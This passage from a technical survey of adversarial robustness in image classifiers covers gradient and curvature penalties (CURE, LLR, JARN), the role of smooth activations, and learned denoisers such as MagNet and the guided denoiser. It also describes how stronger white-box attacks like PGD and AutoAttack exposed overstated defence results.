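A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss at the training images, but an attacker can move to any point within a set distance of an image. A small slope at the image itself protects this whole region only if the slope stays small throughout it, as the first-order calculation behind the penalty assumes.

### Curvature and the second-order term

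The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the slope changes:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of pixels. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the curvature $u^\top Hu$ is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the image moves along $u$.

Suppose that training has made the gradient $g$ zero at some image, but the curvature along one direction is 40. An attacker who moves a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in that direction raises the loss by $\tfrac12\times40\times0.5^2=5$. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the move multiplies the true class's probability by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, so even a network that was certain of the right answer would now give it a probability below 1%. A loss with no curvature would need a slope of 10 to rise as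 much over the same distance. The gradient penalty at this image is zero, so it does nothing to prevent this attack.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived bounds on the smallest Euclidean change $r$ that fools a two-class network when the quadratic approximation holds. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to flip the label, $\nu$ the largest curvature in any direction, and $u$ the direction in which it occurs. Along a line where the loss starts with slope $s$ and has constant curvature $\nu$, it rises by $c$ over a distance of

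$$D(s)=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu}.$$

The length of $r$ is at least $D(\|g\|)$, the distance if the gradient pointed exactly along $u$, and at most $D(|g^\top u|)$, the distance if the attacker moves along $u$.

Both bounds fall as the curvature grows. As the gradient shrinks to zero, both rise towards $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, which is the most a gradient penalty can achieve if it leaves the curvature unchanged. For a two-class network that gives the correct class a probability of 1, $c$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With a curvature of 40, the attacker never needs to move farther than about 0.19, however flat the loss is at the image. Doubling that distance requires cutting the curvature to a quarter.

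Curvature also weakens the case for squaring the norm, which rested on an attacker who maximises the increase in loss minus $\|\delta\|^2/2\tau$. If no direction has a curvature above $C$, Finlay and Oberman show that this attacker's net gain is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{2(1-\tau C)}\,\|g\|^2,$$

provided that $\tau C$ is below 1. Once $\tau C$ exceeds 1, the curvature can raise the loss faster than the cost of distance grows, and the size of the gradient no longer limits the attacker.

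Most networks of the time fit this smooth picture badly because they used ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. The second derivatives of its logits are zero almost everywhere, and the slope jumps where one linear piece meets the next. A Hessian computed at a single point misses these jumps. Finlay and Oberman warn that a very small change to the input can rapidly increase the loss of such a network, even when the gradient at the input is small. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in a recent method, which describes the network within one linear piece close to the input, whereas PGD can cross into others.

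### Hiding the gradient without removing the steep region

An optimiser can lower the gradient penalty equally well by flattening the loss across the whole region around each training image or only in a small patch around it. The small patch produces gradient masking. If the loss is level within a distance of 0.01 of the image and climbs steeply beyond that, the penalty at the image is still zero. FGSM then takes the sign of a gradient that is zero or nearly so, which gives it no useful direction. PGD has the same problem if it starts at the image itself, though a random start outside the patch may avoid this problem.

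Curvature alone does not hide adversarial examples. In the earlier example with a curvature of 40, the slope is already 0.4 at a distance of 0.01 and points towards the adversarial example, so PGD with a random start would soon find it. Masking requires a loss surface so irregular that nearby gradients barely indicate where the loss is high.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this irregularity. They took the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

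$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g^\top\delta\big| .$$

They trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially at 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps. $\gamma$ was on the order of 10 with one or two steps and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. The networks trained with one or two steps classified about 84% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% under the strongest attack. Accuracy under that attack was 45.91% with four steps and 46.14% with sixteen. Because these networks were trained adversarially, the collapse at one or two steps is only indirect evidence about the gradient penalty.

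Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) provide some direct evidence in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*. They penalised the $L_1$ norm of the gradient of every output in three ReLU networks trained on MNIST. Under FGSM at $\epsilon=0.3$, moving from the weakest penalty to the strongest raised accuracy from 22.6% to 45.1% on one network but only from 3.2% to 6.4% on another. They found it very hard to make the derivatives small by penalising the training points alone, and got better results when they also penalised the gradient at an FGSM example near each point. Adding this two-point penalty to FGSM training improved accuracy at the same budget by one or two percentage points on two networks and slightly reduced it on the third. To save time, these combined runs penalised the gradient of the summed outputs, which is a weaker constraint because the gradients of different classes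 can cancel. All the attacks were FGSM, so masking cannot be ruled out.

### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first examined how adversarial training changes the loss surface. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature along its principal directions, dropped sharply. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. The extra training raised these figures to 61.0% and 56.9%. FGSM was then almost as effective as PGD, as one would expect if the retrained network's loss is close to linear.

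This seems to conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The two can be reconciled because linearity makes the worst direction easy to find, but the damage depends on how steep the loss is, so a loss that is both linear and shallow is safe.

To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature directly. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$. This equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random vectors $z$ with independent standard normal entries, and two gradients are enough to approximate $Hz$:

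$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

A finite step $h$ also picks up the jumps between linear pieces that an exact second derivative would miss. Averaging over many random directions would be slow, so CURE uses a single direction, the sign of the input gradient scaled to length 1. The choice is sensible because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is highest. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, against about 0.02 for two random directions. The penalty is then

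$$\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|_2^2 .$$

It takes two backward passes, and 20 epochs of further training on an already trained network were enough.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide ResNet trained with CURE kept 41.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. For ResNet-18, the figures were 36.3% and 43.7%. Because small gradients can give a false impression of safety, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked the wide network for gradient masking. A hundred steps of PGD reduced its accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that estimates gradients from loss values alone left it at 44.5%. They suggested that the gap to adversarial training came from higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

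AutoAttack later gave 38.50% for the wide network and 33.70% for the ResNet-18, drops of 2.9 and 2.6 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost about the same amount, 3.0 points. The protection was therefore real, and the original tests overstated it no more than tests of adversarial training did.

### Local linearity regularisation

CURE compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at one other point. Qin and colleagues wanted control over the whole region, and their measure $\gamma$ provides it, because for every change within the budget

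$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\le|g^\top\delta|+\gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

This holds exactly, with no quadratic approximation. In the example with zero slope and a curvature of 40, the first term is zero and $\gamma$, taken over the Euclidean budget of 0.5, is 5, so a penalty on $\gamma$ acts on precisely the danger that a gradient penalty misses. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) minimises

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x)+\mu\,|g^\top\delta^*| ,$$

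where $\delta^*$ is the change at which the linear approximation is worst.

Finding $\delta^*$ takes a search by gradient steps, as in adversarial training, but the search can be much shorter. With two steps and the slope term switched off ($\mu=0$), an LLR network kept 44.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, where two-step adversarial training had given 0%. That the slope term can be dropped at all is surprising. The reason lies in the usual loss, for which Qin and colleagues proved that

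$$|g^\top\delta|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\,\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x)+e\big)} ,$$

where $p$ is the probability given to the true class and $e$ is the error of a local quadratic model of the loss. When the logits change quickly, the probabilities change with them and the loss bends, so a steep slope also shows up as a departure from linearity. On ImageNet the slope term still helped in practice.

Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, which has a similar shape but no corner, because the regulariser is valid only for a smooth loss. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, LLR reached 52.81% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training with the same architecture and activation. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% on 1,000 test images, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The advantage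 disappeared at 16/255, where both methods had about 6% accuracy under attack and LLR's accuracy on clean images fell to 51.2%.

They also re-ran CURE with softplus. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, their version had 45.43% accuracy and the published CURE network had 37.57%. In hindsight this looks like an early sign that smooth activations matter, but they credited most of the gains in their re-runs to a better learning-rate schedule and did not separate the effects of the two changes.

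LLR's score survived AutoAttack better than any other that Croce and Hein checked. Of their 49 models without a random component, it was the only one whose accuracy did not fall below its authors' own figure. (Qin and colleagues had used up to 180 random restarts of PGD with 200 steps each, which is much more computation than AutoAttack uses.)

On every batch, LLR searches the attacker's region for a point where the loss is far from linear, rather than applying a penalty at the data points, so it is closer to adversarial training than to double backpropagation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines the two approaches, adding a penalty on the same linearity error to adversarial training to prevent the sudden collapse seen in versions that use less compute. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead computes a provable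 upper bound on a network's curvature from bounds on its layers and penalises that bound during training.

### Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks

The input gradients of adversarially trained networks look a little like the images, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) asked whether, conversely, training a network to have image-like gradients would make it robust.

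Their method, JARN, borrows the set-up of a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. In JARN, a small adaptor layer rescales the input gradient of the classifier's loss to the range of pixel values, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the result from training images. The classifier learns to classify correctly and, at the same time, to produce gradients that the discriminator mistakes for training images once they are rescaled. Chan and colleagues also added uniform random noise to the training images.

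The objective does not limit how steep the loss is, at the data points or anywhere else, because the adaptor can turn both large and small gradients into plausible pictures. The supporting theory relies on an upper bound for a linearised measure of robustness. That bound rises as the gradient aligns with the image, but the robustness measure itself need not rise with it.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, JARN's accuracy was 67.2% under FGSM, 50.0% under 5 steps of PGD, 27.6% under 10 and 15.5% under 20. This steep decline suggests that accuracy would fall further under longer attacks. Much of JARN's robustness also came from the random noise, since a network trained with the noise alone had 67.4% accuracy under FGSM and 44.6% under 5 steps of PGD.

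Chan and colleagues tested JARN for gradient masking. It kept 76.7% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from an adversarially trained network, far above the 15.5% under the white-box attack, and they concluded that the defence did not rely on masked gradients. They were partly right, because JARN's gradients did lead to adversarial examples, but 20 ordinary steps were too few to reach most of them, so the 15.5% was unreliable. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.26%, and its version of PGD, using the usual loss and 100 steps, reached 2.06% alone. The random search, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 71.43%, so testing with it alone would have made the defence look excellent.

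Croce and Hein's figures for all three methods at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 show how differently they fared:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy claimed | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE, wide ResNet | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| JARN | 93.79% | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

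Unlike JARN, CURE and LLR limit how the loss changes away from the image, and both kept most or all of their claimed accuracy.

Chan and colleagues also ran double backpropagation as a baseline. Its accuracy was 28.3% under FGSM and 0.05% under 5 steps of PGD, much worse than the 41% that Finlay and Oberman reported for their finite-difference penalty at the same budget. The baseline's clean accuracy was 95.7%, slightly above the undefended network's 95.0%, so the penalty was probably too weak for a fair test.

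### Smooth activations change the verdict

By 2020 the plain gradient penalty looked like a dead end on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tried it again on a modern network and got a very different result. They used a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that processes an image in patches and has smooth activations. Starting from a network with ordinary training, they trained on clean ImageNet images for 100 epochs with double backpropagation and the objective

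$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\epsilon=4/255$ and $\sigma=0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of the pixels before they enter the network. The quantity multiplied by 1.2 is the first-order estimate of how much an attacker with the full budget can raise the loss, so the objective weights that estimate one and a half times as heavily as the loss itself.

| Swin transformer on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 2/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
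|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training, 3 PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with about 63% of the computation, and without using adversarial examples. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

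To find out why earlier attempts had done so badly, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function. They replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. The swap ruined the network's accuracy, so they retrained every version, including the ReLU one, for three epochs. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training.

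| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack at 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The smooth functions improved adversarial training by one or two points and the gradient penalty by more than 23. The ReLU network with the penalty could no longer classify clean images, so it was not a model that looked robust and then broke.

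Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace the problem to the second backward pass. ReLU's derivative is 0 or 1, so the input gradient depends on which units are switched on as well as on the weights. Double backpropagation computes how the penalty changes with the weights while that on–off pattern stays fixed, but an actual update can flip units and make the input gradient jump in a way the calculation leaves out. With a smooth activation, the gradient changes gradually and the second pass includes the change. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which deals with networks that rely on misleading cues in their training data, switched to GELU for a related reason. Its curvature penalty uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a ReLU classifier, so the penalty would vanish.

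The choice of optimiser also mattered. The size of the gradient changes drastically at the start of training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed a small starting learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight. Without these, accuracy collapsed even on smooth networks once the penalty was strong enough to compete with adversarial training. Earlier researchers may have run into the same problem and settled for weaker penalties. The ResNet-50 comparison used a single penalty strength, so it does not show how well a ReLU network would do with a milder one. Finlay and Oberman got useful robustness from ReLU networks, perhaps because their finite step can cross from one linear piece to another, so that their penalty reflects some of the jumps in the gradient.

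A defence that shrinks gradients may only be masking them, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the Swin network. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. Accuracy was 63.59% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network and 54% under PGD on the network's own gradients, which is normally the stronger attack. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They did not design an attack specifically for the gradient penalty, arguing that AutoAttack already includes a gradient-free search and losses other than the one whose gradient they had shrunk. That argument is reasonable for a deterministic network with no preprocessing.

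They also compared the penalty with single-step adversarial training on the same Swin network. The single-step version collapsed partway through training, and at epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. The gradient penalty did not collapse at this budget, even though the two methods are closely related at small budgets.

The result carried over to CIFAR-10, where a small ResNet attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255 had 39.60% accuracy with the penalty and 42.05% with three-step adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 77.74% with the penalty and 69.81% with adversarial training. The adversarial training baseline is modest, since Mądry and colleagues' larger network reaches 44.04% under AutoAttack.

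JARN's central idea also did better in this setting. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network so that the gradient of a class's logit lined up with the edges in the image, with no penalty on the gradient's size. The network kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Two close variants failed: one that used the gradient of the loss did not converge, and one that used absolute values learned a shortcut in which the gradient flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel. Image-like gradients can therefore help, but the result depends heavily on how the training defines them.

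Nobody seems to have published a direct replication by late 2026, and the closest recent work concerns adversarial training or other problems. Vision transformers now use smooth activations by default, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes, so newer networks often already meet the condition that older ones did not. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that gently curved activations largely prevent the loss of robustness on test images that sets in late in adversarial training. But smoother is not always better, since *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in three forms of adversarial training, robustness peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. GELU's is about 0.8, so the best functions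 in that study bent more sharply than GELU, though still without a corner. It is still unclear whether the same range suits a gradient penalty, which relies on second derivatives to train at all.

### Failures of principle and failures of optimisation

If training flattens the loss at the data points but the model is still easy to fool, the gradient penalty has failed in principle. If training cannot flatten the loss, or can do so only by making the classifier much less accurate, the failure is one of optimisation. The size of the input gradients and the accuracy on clean images are usually enough to tell which has happened.

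By this test, the ReLU version of the ResNet-50 is a clear failure of optimisation. Seck and colleagues' difficulty in making derivatives small on ReLU networks looks like a milder case. Neither result is much evidence of how robust a network becomes once its loss is flat at the data points. JARN belongs in neither group, because its objective was not designed to make the slope small.

The Swin network is the best available measure of the failure in principle, because its training succeeded. At clean images, its input gradient had the same average Euclidean norm as the adversarially trained network's, 0.31, and its largest curvature was almost the same, 0.79 against 0.75. The undefended network's largest curvature was around a million. The penalty had removed nearly all the curvature at the images without targeting it, which one would not expect from the second-order argument alone. Along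 the path of an attack, however, the gradient and the curvature grew faster than in the adversarially trained network. The gap in robust accuracy between the two networks also widened with the attack budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. This pattern is expected from a method that controls the loss only at the centre of the region, but this network lost only a few percentage points of robust accuracy relative to adversarial training, whereas the older failures had suggested that it would lose nearly all of it.

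## Learned denoisers placed in front of the classifier

A gradient penalty changes the classifier's weights. A denoiser leaves the classifier alone and changes the image it receives. The defender trains a second network, $g$, to turn a perturbed image back into the clean one, and the classifier $f$ then labels $g(x)$ instead of $x$. If $x'$ is a perturbed version of a training image $x$, the usual objective is

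$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\,\|g(x')-x\|_2^2 .$$

Most of these denoisers are autoencoders. An encoder compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Defenders hope that the compression keeps the features that identify a digit as a 3, for example, and discards the perturbation. This is practical because a defender can put a denoiser in front of a classifier that someone else trained, and one denoiser may work for several classifiers.

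### Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders

Gu and Rigazio tested learned denoisers in 2014, before they turned to the Deep Contractive Network. Blurring the images or adding noise had corrected little more than half of their adversarial examples. They then trained an autoencoder with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 256 units on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. They trained it to turn adversarial examples made on one classifier back into the original digits, and to return clean digits unchanged.

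Before denoising, at least 99.6% of the adversarial examples fooled the classifier they were made for. Denoising reduced the error rate to between 2.2% and 2.7% when the autoencoder had been trained on examples made for the same classifier. On examples made for the other three classifiers, the error rate was at most 9.2%, so every autoencoder corrected at least 90% of the adversarial errors.

Gu and Rigazio also trained an autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise, without using any adversarial examples, and it did nearly as well. Error rates on adversarial examples fell to between 4.9% and 11.5% when the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and to between 10.0% and 16.3% when it was 0.5. They concluded that adversarial perturbations have a simple structure that is easy to remove.

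An attack on the autoencoder and classifier together, treated as one longer network, succeeded again and needed smaller changes to the input than an attack on the classifier alone.

| MNIST classifier | Clean error, alone | Clean error, with autoencoder | Error on the old adversarial examples, with autoencoder | Distortion needed, alone | Distortion needed, joined network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
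| Two layers of 100 units | 1.77% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.65% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Built on an autoencoder | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.90% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The average distortion fell by between 41% and 60%, so against an attacker who knew about it, the denoiser was worse than no defence. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had extra blind spots because its training ignored the classification task. The version trained on Gaussian noise had the same weakness, which they attributed to imperfect training. They also noted that an attacker can always backpropagate the error signal through a preprocessing step to find new adversarial examples.

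### The gradient of the joined network

The chain rule shows how this works. Write $z=g(x)$ for the denoised image and $h=\nabla_z L(f(z),y)$ for the classifier's own input gradient at that image. The gradient for the joined network is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)=J_g(x)^\top h ,$$

where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the denoiser. The attacker does not need to compute this matrix. The backward pass that produces $h$ simply continues through the layers of $g$, as it would in any deeper network. Autoencoders consist of convolutions, activations and resizing steps, all of which have usable derivatives, so FGSM and PGD work on the joined network without modification.

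The formula also shows that the training guarantees little. Suppose the denoiser has learned to remove a perturbation $\delta$ from an image, so that $g(x+\delta)\approx g(x)$. To first order, this means $J_g\delta\approx 0$, so the new gradient has almost no component along $\delta$ and the old attack fails. But for an MNIST digit, this condition covers only one direction out of 784, and the attacker can use the others.

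A denoiser can also amplify changes in some directions, which would account for the smaller distortions. If a change of 0.01 at the input moves the denoised image by 0.03, in a direction where the classifier's loss has a slope of 2, the loss of the joined network has a slope of 6. The attacker then needs only a third of the change needed against the classifier alone.

The gradients here are accurate and easy to obtain, so there is no gradient masking, and a defence of this kind looks strong only if the tester leaves the denoiser out of the attack. The evaluation of a later defence, Sabre, made a similar mistake. Sabre's preprocessing was fully differentiable, but the evaluation code used BPDA anyway, which replaced the real gradient with a cruder one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that removing the BPDA wrapper, a one-line change, brought accuracy on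 MNIST below 5% at a budget of 0.3. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, accuracy fell to 0%.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) is a more elaborate system that needs no adversarial examples for training. Meng and Chen assumed that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a thin curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and that adversarial examples mostly lie off it. An autoencoder trained only on natural images should reproduce those images well and pull nearby points towards the surface.

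MagNet uses autoencoders in two ways, in detectors meant to catch large perturbations and in a reformer meant to undo small ones. The detectors reject an image $x$ if the reconstruction error $\|x-g(x)\|$ is too large, where $g$ is an autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, further detectors reject the image if the classifier's output probabilities for $x$ and $g(x)$ differ too much. Images that pass go to the reformer, an autoencoder whose output the classifier then labels.

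MagNet rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of the adversarial examples from nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and 92.0% from the tenth. On CIFAR-10 the figures ranged from 76.3% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. All the attacks targeted the classifier alone.

Meng and Chen reported that when the Carlini–Wagner attack also targeted the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded, and they argued that a classifier with a defence attached is itself an imperfect classifier. They proposed instead to defend against a grey-box attacker, who knows everything about the defence except its weights. They trained eight autoencoders together, with a loss term that rewarded differences between them, and picked one at random for each test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 80.3% and 81.7% when the attacker had prepared for one of the eight.

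This result is weaker than it looks, because the protection came almost entirely from assuming that the attacker prepares for only one autoencoder. Accuracy was about 0% if the attacker had guessed the right autoencoder and usually above 90% otherwise. An attacker who guesses wrong seven times in eight leaves an accuracy of about 81%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, dropped that assumption. They never used the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and looked for one image that fooled all of them, by minimising

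$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j \ell_t\big(R_j(x')\big)+d\sum_j\max\big(0,\,D_j(x')-\tau_j\big).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the part of the Carlini–Wagner objective that measures how far the target class $t$ is from being the predicted class, and the middle term sums it over the attacker's own reformers $R_j$. The last term is positive whenever one of the attacker's detectors $D_j$ gives a score above its threshold $\tau_j$. Carlini and Wagner made these thresholds stricter than the defender's, flagging 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed their detectors would probably pass the defender's too.

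The images transferred to the real MagNet, which classified them as the randomly chosen target label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average Euclidean distortion was 2.25 on MNIST, compared with 1.64 with no defence, and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.30. Unlike Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, MagNet made attacks somewhat harder, but the changes to the images were still small.

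Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a denoiser trained with a discriminator to produce clean-looking images, by running their standard attack on the denoiser and classifier as a single network. On the resulting adversarial examples, APE-GAN enlarged the perturbations it was meant to remove, raising the average distance from the original image from 4.3 to 5.8.

### The high-level representation guided denoiser

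In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) worked on ImageNet, whose images are much larger than those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their denoiser was a U-net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. It predicted the perturbation and subtracted it from the input, so it did not have to reconstruct the whole image.

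They first trained the U-net to minimise the error in the pixels. For attacks on the classifier at 16/255, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. To find out why, they compared the activations $f_l$ at each layer $l$ of the classifier for the clean image $x$ and the denoised image $\hat x$:

$$E_l=\frac{\|f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}.$$

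The denoised image's relative error was small at the input but grew through the layers, and at the top it was nearly as large as the adversarial image's. Liao and colleagues called this growth the error amplification effect. Random noise did not grow in the same way. The effect fits the linear picture of adversarial examples, in which the damage depends on how well a perturbation lines up with the gradient. A pixel loss penalises errors of the same size equally, whether their direction is harmful or harmless.

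They therefore replaced the pixel loss with

$$\|f_l(g(x'))-f_l(x)\|_1 ,$$

taking $l$ to be either the last convolutional layer or the logits. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the denoiser until the denoised image produces nearly the same high-level response as the clean one. They trained it on 210,000 adversarial images made from 30,000 photographs, using FGSM and short iterated versions of it. The table compares it with the pixel-trained U-net and with ensemble adversarial training, which trains on single-step examples made on several networks.

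| Defence on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Attacks using the classifier, 4/255 | Attacks using the classifier, 16/255 | Attacks using another network, 4/255 | Attacks using another network, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
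| U-net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The denoiser also protected a different classifier from the one that had guided its training, and it worked on 250 object classes that were absent from its training data. Its output contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images did. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser works partly by adding a helpful perturbation of its own.

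A version of this denoiser won the defence track of a competition that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. It scored 0.953 against 156 attacks submitted by other teams, and the runner-up scored 0.924. However, the attackers had not designed their submissions for this defence.

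Liao and colleagues called their attacks on the protected classifier "white-box", though they acknowledge in a footnote that the proper term is "oblivious". The attacker knew the classifier's weights but computed gradients through the classifier alone, ignoring the denoiser. The test attacks were also of the same types and used the same networks as those that produced the denoiser's training images.

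Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. At 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could produce any chosen label with 100% success. They also broke pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with their neighbours. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had already reduced accuracy with the denoiser to 0% at 2/255. Adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier left it at 75%, so a transfer test can show almost no loss of accuracy on a model with no robustness.

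The denoiser trained on the classifier's outputs failed just as completely as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder. This is evidence against their explanation that the autoencoder was weak because its training ignored the classifier. More likely, both failed because neither team trained its denoiser on attacks against the combined denoiser and classifier.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, put several denoisers, including the guided one, in front of CIFAR-10 classifiers that had already had adversarial training. When attacks targeted the denoiser and classifier together, the denoisers could make these classifiers much less robust than they were alone. Denoising increased the average $L_1$ distance between an adversarial image and its original from 7.51 to 18.68. Retraining the denoisers on these joint attacks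 restored only part of the lost robustness. The researchers' own method, which adds a penalty on how far the attacks can move the classifier's internal features, restored more. It amounts to a second round of adversarial training, with the classifier's weights frozen.

### Attackers who do not know about the denoiser

A defender could reply that most attackers will not know about the denoiser. Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, left out the white-box case on the grounds that an attacker is highly unlikely to know so much. Against FGSM on MNIST, their denoising autoencoder raised average accuracy from 13.76% to 95.55% over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.5. When the attacker used a network with a different architecture, the average with the denoiser was only 78.37%. This suggests that the autoencoder had partly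 learned to recognise the perturbations of the network used to train it. (High accuracy at 0.5 is also a sign of a weak attack, since no defence can work at that budget.)

Athalye and Carlini reject the reply altogether. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against it. A serious attacker will consider that there may be a defence, and even in a black-box setting, only its exact parameters are supposed to be secret. The objection is sound for any system that a motivated person might attack, but it leaves open whether denoisers at least stop careless attackers.

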